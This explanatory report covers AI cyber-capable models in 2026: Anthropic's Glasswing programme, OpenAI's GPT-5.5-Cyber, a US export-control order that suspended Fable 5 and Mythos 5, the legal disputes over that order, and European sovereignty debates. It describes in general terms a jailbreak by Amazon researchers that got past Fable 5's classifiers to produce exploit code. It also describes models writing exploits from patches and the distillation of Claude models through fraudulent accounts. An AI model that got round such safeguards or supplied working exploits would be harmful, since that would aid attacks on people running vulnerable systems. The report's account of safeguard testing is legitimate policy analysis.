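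Daybreak, OpenAI's wider effort, adds tools and partnerships to the access scheme. On 22 June, two days after VivaTech closed, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was more capable as well as more permissive. It scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, compared with about 26% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also let security companies, including Cisco, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into the products they sell, so their customers would benefit from the model without direct access to it.

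That last step addresses a weakness of staggered release. The organisations easiest to vet are large and already have security teams, while a small hospital or town council is unlikely to be chosen for early access. OpenAI wrote that such capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", a position that also helped it distinguish itself from Anthropic.

### European bodies in and out

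For the first eight weeks of Glasswing, no EU institution had Mythos Preview. According to the privacy association IAPP, Anthropic turned down a meeting in early May with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. On 11 May OpenAI offered the EU access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. The European Commission welcomed the offer and said its talks with Anthropic were at a different stage (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model*). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August.

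The Commission sought access to Mythos before August. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to request it. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) called ENISA the first EU agency to get the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO also received access.

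The June expansion also took in organisations from France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* quotes this list from a TechCrunch article, which relied on one anonymous source of the Financial Times. Since Anthropic named none of the organisations, a French bank or a German power company could not tell from public information whether its suppliers had used the model. OpenAI was more open about the governments it worked with. By 22 June it had Trusted Access partnerships with France, Germany and ENISA, and it described a "growing and trusted partnership" with the British government. Britain's AI Security Institute had also been testing Mythos Preview since before most of Europe could use it.

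Anthropic may not have been free to move faster. In early May, Axios cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged the company not to broaden access. On the day VivaTech opened, the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) complained that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American lab. CEPS wanted the EU's AI Office to be able to test the hacking abilities of models itself. Such tests would help the EU judge how dangerous a model is, but they would not give European companies a model to repair their software with, and even a well-equipped office would first have to obtain the model it wanted to test. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 became public only in September, when a Commission spokesperson confirmed it to Newman (2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

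### The argument at the show

In Paris, Peter DeSantis of Amazon told Nolan that AI would favour defenders in the long term. "But the concern is short term," he added. Security teams were still working out what kinds of attack the new models made possible. They had not yet updated their tools and habits, and attackers might adapt sooner.

DeSantis had a stake in Glasswing, since Amazon's cloud business was a partner and one of the services through which members could use Mythos Preview. He did not say how long the short term would be. Carlini and colleagues hold the same view and explain it more fully. They compare AI models to fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs to see what makes it crash. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared, correctly, that they would help attackers. But developers adopted them too, and fuzzing is now a routine part of protecting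 open-source software. In the same way, a developer with a strong AI model can remove flaws before releasing a program, so attackers never see them.

The comparison with fuzzers supports the long-term claim better for new software than for old. Developers can check new code before anyone runs it, but code already running in hospitals, factories and home routers needs a patch that one person has to write and another has to install. Carlini and colleagues themselves advise companies to plan for a critical flaw in a program whose developer no longer supports it. Attackers also gain more from Mythos Preview than they did from fuzzers, because fuzzers only find crashes, while Mythos Preview can also write the exploit.

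Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI defended the tiers, telling Nolan that the purpose of staggered releases was to "be responsible and help accelerate cyber defense". OpenAI's public models had safeguards suitable for broad use, and its more capable cyber models were available only through the levels of Trusted Access. This policy depends on the public models' safeguards holding against people who try to get around them and on vetted users keeping their accounts secure, neither of which Sottiaux could guarantee. It also does nothing about models from companies that take no such precautions. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, made this objection to Anthropic's approach and argued that restricting a release "only buys time".

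### Patching as the bottleneck

Extra time helps defenders only if they use it to patch. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found, partly because Anthropic had not yet reported most of them. Its contractors first checked the most serious ones by hand to avoid sending maintainers too many false alarms.

By May, Anthropic had told maintainers of open-source projects about an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts flaws of every severity and reports 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws across 281 projects, or 6%. Maintainers seem to have dealt with the serious flaws first. Anthropic expected many more patches, since developers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it had probably missed some unannounced patches.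 But it acknowledged that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down its reports.

The delay varied among companies and projects. Mozilla, which has paid staff and maintains its own code, fixed its 271 flaws for a single release. Corporate customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that uses a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this was mainly because they were fixing their own software. Open-source projects, by contrast, often depend on a few volunteers. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard in which 94% of widely used projects had fewer than ten developers writing over 90% of the new code.

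On 22 June, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits announced Patch the Planet, a programme in which OpenAI pays security researchers to work with the maintainers of open-source projects. More than 30 projects had signed up, including curl, Python and Go. The researchers ask maintainers what they need, remove duplicates and false alarms, and help write and test the fixes. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) reports that a human engineer reviews every finding before a maintainer sees it. In the first five days, Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects, found hundreds of issues and got dozens of patches accepted.

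This was a sensible design because it added people where the work was piling up. But it covered only 30 projects, about 3% of the more than 1,000 open-source projects in which Mythos Preview had reported a total of over 23,000 possible flaws by May. Later figures suggest the backlog remained. Five months into Glasswing, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes for 26,153 findings, or 0.8%, though most findings had still not reached a maintainer.

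Releasing a patch carries a risk, because anyone can use the changed code to locate the flaw. Attackers have long studied patches for this reason, but writing an exploit from one used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview patches for 21 flaws in the kernel, or core, of Microsoft Windows, all made public after the model's training data ended. The model could crash the machine with 18 of the flaws, and it built eight distinct exploits for roughly $2,000 each. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the first proof of concept took 31 minutes and the slowest exploit took 5.7 hours. The model also built eight exploits from 18 Firefox patches.

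Companies usually cannot install a patch that fast. Their technicians often test it first, in case it crashes something else, and many updates require them to shut a system down. If attackers had a model like Mythos Preview, the many patches that Glasswing was meant to produce would put slow updaters in more danger for a while. Customers would benefit from the head start only after they installed the patches, while software makers would benefit immediately.

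### How long the head start might last

On the day of the launch, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for such dangers, estimated that other companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months, Axios (2026) reported. An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that defenders know of 10,000 serious flaws, that no new ones turn up, and that each month they patch 15% of those that remain. The number left after *n* months is

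10,000 × 0.85ⁿ

If attackers get an equally good model after 18 months, they will find about 540 of the flaws still open. If they get it after six months, they will find 3,770, and if they get it after one month, 8,500. The speed of patching matters just as much. If defenders patched 30% a month instead, only about 1,180 flaws would still be open after six months. Real patching is less regular than this, since people tend to fix the easy flaws first and some machines never receive an update.

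OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, about two weeks after Graham's estimate. By the end of the month, the UK institute had published the model's score of two in ten, compared with three in ten for Mythos Preview. Axios concluded that the head start was disappearing faster than expected. On those numbers, the hypothetical defenders would have been closer to the 8,500 flaws than to the 3,770.

However, the near-equal scores compared GPT-5.5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and Glasswing members were using a stronger version. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was roughly four months of normal progress behind that stronger version. At the normal pace, OpenAI would have caught up around the end of the summer, a little sooner than the short end of Graham's range. Graham was therefore probably too optimistic, but by a month or two, not the five months the first scores suggested.

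Defenders keep their head start until attackers can use a model comparable to Mythos without safeguards, even if a rival company has already built one. GPT-5.5 refused many hacking requests from ordinary users, and OpenAI released its more permissive versions only to people it had vetted. Attackers might steal a model, get around its safeguards, or download an open-weight model and remove the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in April that Mythos was "not a special model" and expected Chinese models that anyone could download to match it within a year and a half, according to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026). *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones, which would bring the date forward to about November 2026.

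Chinese developers could shorten the gap by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In the week after VivaTech, Nolan reported that Anthropic had accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 28.8 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models between April and June. Keeping Mythos Preview off general sale made it harder to copy this way. This is an argument for staggered release, though neither DeSantis nor Sottiaux made it in Nolan's report.

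Defenders may already have lost their head start, at least in finding flaws. Axios wrote on 8 June that some open-source models were finding bugs about as well as Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Google announced on 11 May that it had caught a major cybercrime group that had used AI to discover a previously unknown flaw and planned to exploit it on a large scale. Google called it the first such case.

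## The US order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, the same day that Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it.

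One section of the 2 June order said that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models. The two actions are legally compatible, because the disclaimer applies only to that section and Commerce relied on older powers over exports. Still, the order gave little hint that such a letter would follow. None of the procedures it promised existed yet, since officials had until August to write them.

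### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same trained model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions on hacking tasks and was available only to Glasswing members, as a replacement for Mythos Preview. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

Fable 5's most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

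Anyone who got past all the safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 without success, although Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic wrote that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them so slow and costly that its staff would catch them before anyone used them at scale.

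### Amazon's warning and the events of 12 June

That week, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

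Amazon was an unlikely source of trouble for Anthropic because it had invested at least $13 billion in the company, belonged to Glasswing and sold Anthropic's models through its cloud. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected the government to react as it did, and Amazon would say only that governments often ask its advice on security risks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

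Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m. in Washington, according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Some later accounts, including HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), say Anthropic had 90 minutes to obey the Commerce Department's directive. In Axios' timeline, the deadline passed without a shutdown before the directive arrived. The formal letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

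Anthropic and the US government had been on bad terms for months. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which Anthropic was fighting in court. Glasswing then caused a second dispute. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company when the government asked, according to a source close to it, but the NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

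This history suggests that Amazon's report was not the whole cause. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler had an obvious reason to say so, but if the NSA was already asking for controls, Jassy's call probably affected the timing of the restrictions more than the government's wish to impose them.

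### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The requirement therefore covered a bank in Frankfurt, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees in San Francisco.

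Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because an address shows roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship. A French student in Boston, for example, would still have had access. The order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including users in the United States.

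| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The general public | Glasswing members |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | US organisations on a government-approved list |
| From 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

It is therefore wrong to describe the episode as America cutting off Europe. The wider shutdown was intended, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The official said that Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to announce the letter, and that Amodei called back that night after realising it would mean taking the models offline. Lutnick reportedly told him that was the goal. Anthropic's other models stayed available everywhere, so Europeans and Americans could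 both still use Opus 4.8.

Europeans still had more reason to worry than Americans did. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American, and the company could fix that. HSF Kramer notes that while the order was in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply. If the order had lasted, Anthropic might have reopened Fable 5 only to verified Americans. Similarly, the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5, on 26 June, were all American.

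### The legal tool and the provisions Lutnick cited

An export control is a legal rule requiring a licence to provide listed goods, software or technology to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies such controls to products with both civilian and military uses. It does so through the Export Administration Regulations, under the authority of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

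BIS normally controls a product by publishing a rule. It can act faster by sending one company a private "is informed" letter, saying that the company now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Anthropic received the same kind of letter, but it covered an AI model rather than hardware, and applied to foreigners anywhere rather than to a few suspect buyers.

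Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk has a factual basis, given what Mythos 5 can do, but it finds no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Commerce could reply that a Russian officer can open an account from Brussels, but Lutnick did not argue this in his letter or give any other reason why the restriction was necessary.

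The provision is also poorly suited to ordinary customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires licence applications under section 744.22 to include all known information about the military-intelligence use or user. A Spanish insurance company that wanted Fable 5 to write software would have had no such information to provide.

The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the 2018 act and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires before the government identifies such a technology. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks whether the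 government had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler told the House committee in July that the "is informed" letter had not gone through an interagency review and that such letters do not need one. His answer describes how BIS normally handles these letters but does not explain why the process in section 4817 did not apply.

### Whether using a model over the internet is an export

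US export law distinguishes between a German engineer who types a question into Fable 5 in Munich and one who types the same question in San Francisco. For the engineer in Munich, an export means sending or taking an item out of the United States. For the one in San Francisco, Commerce has to rely on the idea of a "deemed export". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines this as releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, and treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Source code is a program as programmers write it. The rule excludes object code, which is the version a computer runs.

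Whether Anthropic exported anything to either engineer depends on what it gave them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three possibilities. He finds the case for control strongest for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But when customers use Fable 5 over the internet, the weights stay on the provider's servers. A control on the weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but neither engineer. It might also shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

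Commerce might instead treat the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool could arguably qualify. This theory would cover the engineer in Munich, because the answer leaves the United States. It would not cover an answer about a spreadsheet, so to justify a ban on all use, Commerce would also have to claim that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop, produce or use.

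The broadest theory is that access to the running model is itself an export. Rozenshtein calls this "far from clear", since the United States has not traditionally applied export controls to foreigners' use of American software over the internet. BIS issued three advisory opinions to that effect, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and they were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that most of the House thought BIS lacked that power, though a bill that has passed only one chamber does not settle what existing law means.

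Rozenshtein nevertheless found the legal framework "facially plausible", meaning credible before anyone examined the facts. He wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess which laws Commerce had used. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, draws on the letter's text and is more sceptical. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The essay concludes that treating a typed question and its answer as a release is "a considerable stretch", and that without a release Commerce had no authority over foreigners inside the United States.

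Commerce's best reply is that a rival with enough access could distil Fable 5 and so gradually obtain the technology, a danger Anthropic itself has often warned about. The essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of slow and difficult extraction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one. This is a good argument, but it is only an analogy, and a court might decide that copying a frontier model does far more damage than reconstructing an ordinary program.

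Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both find Commerce's case weakest for ordinary remote use, such as that by the European companies at VivaTech. The order was easiest to justify for Anthropic's foreign engineers who work with the weights. Other objections did not depend on the meaning of "export". The regulations exempt some software that is widely available to the public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the order might also violate the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Bullock thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

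No court ruled on whether the directive was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes legal software and has employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Legion's complaint that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion argued that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, and asked the judge to cancel it. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

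Anthropic did not sue. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and a negotiated settlement looked likely to bring its best product back sooner than a lawsuit would. This may have been sensible for the company, but it meant the government never had to defend its reading of the law and could use that reading again.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks described Amazon as a highly credible partner of both sides and said its researchers had shown a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government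 would never have issued the order if the company had paused access or started on a repair.

Anthropic replied the same night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that the vulnerabilities were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. In tests that Anthropic published in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of the exploit. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not take this ability away from anyone, and no American order could have recalled the copies of Kimi K2.7 that people had already downloaded.

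Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the model had done the ordinary defensive work it was meant to do, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 100 security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* also quotes critics of the letter, including Davi Ottenheimer, who opposed the order but complained that some signatories were now playing down hacking abilities they had earlier presented as a threat.

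The government never published its evidence. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, and Kessler said its assessments came from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Accounts of CAISI's conclusions appear to conflict. The US official said CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first repairs inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be accurate, since even the strongest safeguards on the market can fall short of what a security agency wants for such a model.

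The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but it does not settle whether Fable 5 was safe to sell. One administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not comparable threats because they had not reached the level of Mythos. On this view, the answers in Amazon's report mattered less than the model behind the safeguards, and somebody might widen a small gap in those safeguards into a large one. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not rule that out. But no developer knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak, so if any small gap justified a recall, nobody could sell a model this capable to the public.

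Officials may have had another motive. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a report that they suspected Chinese access to Mythos, though that report could not identify the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. Chinese access would fit the military-intelligence provision in Lutnick's letter much better than a jailbreak does, but without evidence this explanation remains speculation.

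### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington for talks over the weekend after the order. By 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, and both models stayed offline throughout VivaTech, which opened the next day. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder with a technical background, took a larger role as the discussions turned to the details of the safeguards.

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. He allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign employees use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the condition that he could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had the stronger safeguards. Officials could vet a short list of companies but not the public.

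On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, after about 18 days offline. The company had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to the approved US organisations, while it continued to discuss its other Glasswing partners with the government.

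According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic said that for models that push the frontier in areas important to national security, it would give the government early access to both the model and its safeguards, and its own staff would help with the tests. It also said it would quickly share information about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for joint research. Much of this resembles the voluntary framework in Trump's order of 2 June, but Anthropic accepted it while its best models were under a ban.

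Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposed scale has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion, so Anthropic would benefit if governments adopted the scale. A common scale would still be useful, because in June the two sides were arguing over whether a jailbreak was "narrow" or a "cyber weapon" without an agreed measure of either.

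The settlement brought the models back but left the government's power as undefined as before. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter of 30 June contains no criteria for reimposing it and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and that the exact terms of the commitments are secret. Spencer Fane is hardly neutral, since it represented Legion, but anyone can check the letter for these gaps. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control naming the technical abilities it is worried about, so that every developer would know in advance whether its next model needed a licence.

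Kessler gave the House committee little sign of such a rule. He expected the government to write more rules on frontier models in time, but said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path. Customers had no part in the settlement. Spencer Fane advises them to cover sudden government shutdowns in their contracts, with provisions for lower fees, help moving to another model and eventually a right to leave. Such a contract would compensate a European company for losing a model, but the company would need a second supplier to keep its software running in the meantime.

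## What AI sovereignty meant to speakers and buyers at the show

Anthropic's two models were still offline when French and German ministers spoke at the opening of VivaTech on 17 June. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digital transformation, said the suspension showed that "rules can change overnight", and that sovereignty meant still being able to act when they did, Euronews reported. Few people at the show would have disagreed with that, but they differed on what a country or company has to own to keep acting. Most of those who gave an answer also had a commercial interest in it.

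### Gomez, Mensch and DeSantis

Aidan Gomez of Cohere set the strictest standard, telling Nolan that sovereignty has to start with national control of infrastructure, meaning chips, power, data centres and private deployment (running a model on machines reserved for one customer). He said countries that could not manage this should form alliances to counter American and Chinese control of the infrastructure. No European country had its own supply of advanced AI chips, so in practice he was recommending alliances for Europe.

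That would suit Cohere, which sells models for private deployment. The requirements Nolan reports do not include a model developed at home, so a French bank could meet them with a Canadian one. An alliance that included Canada would also give Cohere a bigger market. Gomez still has a point about private deployment, because a developer cannot easily withdraw a model running on somebody else's servers.

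Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, spoke at VivaTech and presented at the G7 summit in Evian the same week. He wants Europe to invest in its own AI industry "from electricity to applications", even if governments agree to share the technology with trusted partners. In a blog post quoted by The Innovator, he calls AI the defining source of power in the world and argues that only a full European stack would keep the profits in Europe, where they could pay for research into the next products.

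Mistral would gain more from this plan than almost any other company, since it sells models and rents out computing power. But it still bought its chips from Nvidia, so the European stack was incomplete. The French government promotes Mistral, but The Next Web reports that critics elsewhere in the EU think one national champion is not enough for the whole continent.

Peter DeSantis of Amazon thought both men were asking for too much. He told Nolan that no nation, including the United States, has truly sovereign infrastructure. He is right, since American companies depend on Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory. He proposed that countries keep sensitive data at home and give governments or companies clear control over how AI is governed. They could do both in large shared data centres, which he considered the most practical way to manage capacity, cost and power use.

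Amazon has an obvious interest in that answer, and the argument leaves out how quickly a supplier can do damage, which matters even if every country depends on others. The United States depends on Dutch machines, but the Dutch government could not stop an American data centre overnight by refusing to export new ones. The US government had just taken a model away from customers everywhere within hours, after a warning from Amazon.

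### A shared definition without new money

France and Germany published a joint definition of digital sovereignty on the opening day, and the German digital ministry (BMDS) printed it in full with its announcement, *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026). They define it as the ability to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technology independently and securely, so that the EU, a state, an administration or a private organisation has "final decision-making authority regarding its processes and activities". A company that lost Fable 5 on 12 June lacked that authority over any process that needed the model.

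The governments break the definition down into six dimensions:

- the power to enforce their own legal and security conditions
- the skills to design and use technology
- economic value created in Europe
- protection of data
- the ability to change supplier within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost
- resilient infrastructure

They would apply stricter requirements where the risks are higher, so a hospital's patient records would need more protection than a museum's ticket sales. Strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another, depending on the context.

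Stéfane Fermigier, who co-chairs CNLL, the trade body of the French open-source software industry, sees that last rule as a loophole. Fermigier (2026) argues in *Commentaire — Sur le Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* that it could let through Bleu and S3NS, two French companies that offer Microsoft's and Google's cloud technology. They could offset their dependence on an American supplier with a good score for jobs and investment in Europe. The events of 12 June support this criticism, because a supplier's European jobs don't help a company when the only model it uses goes offline.

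It is also unclear who counts as a trusted partner. The joint paper favours suppliers whose top holding company has its headquarters in the EU or, under certain conditions, in "a trusted international partner state". The governments describe such partners as countries that respect human rights, democracy, the rule of law and basic standards of data protection, but do not name any. Canada would presumably qualify, which would help Cohere. The paper leaves open whether the United States would, which was the awkward question that week.

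The paper is not legally binding. It obliges no EU country to invest, adds nothing to public spending, excludes defence and national security, and sets no conditions for what private companies buy. Fermigier welcomes the definition but complains that it came seven months after a Franco-German summit in Berlin and two weeks after the European Commission proposed its own package. His members would gain from the stricter open-source rules he wants, but the text itself shows the lack of obligations and money. He expects the paper to matter most in negotiations over the EU's proposed law on cloud and AI, if the two governments stick to their criteria there.

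Wildberger and his French counterpart, Anne Le Hénanff, also relaunched the Franco-German Forum for the Future, which was provided for in a 2019 treaty between the two countries. The forum brings together companies, researchers and officials, and the two digital ministries coordinate it. Its first tasks are to draw up a catalogue of sovereign alternatives for public and private buyers and to work out a common way of assessing digital dependencies.

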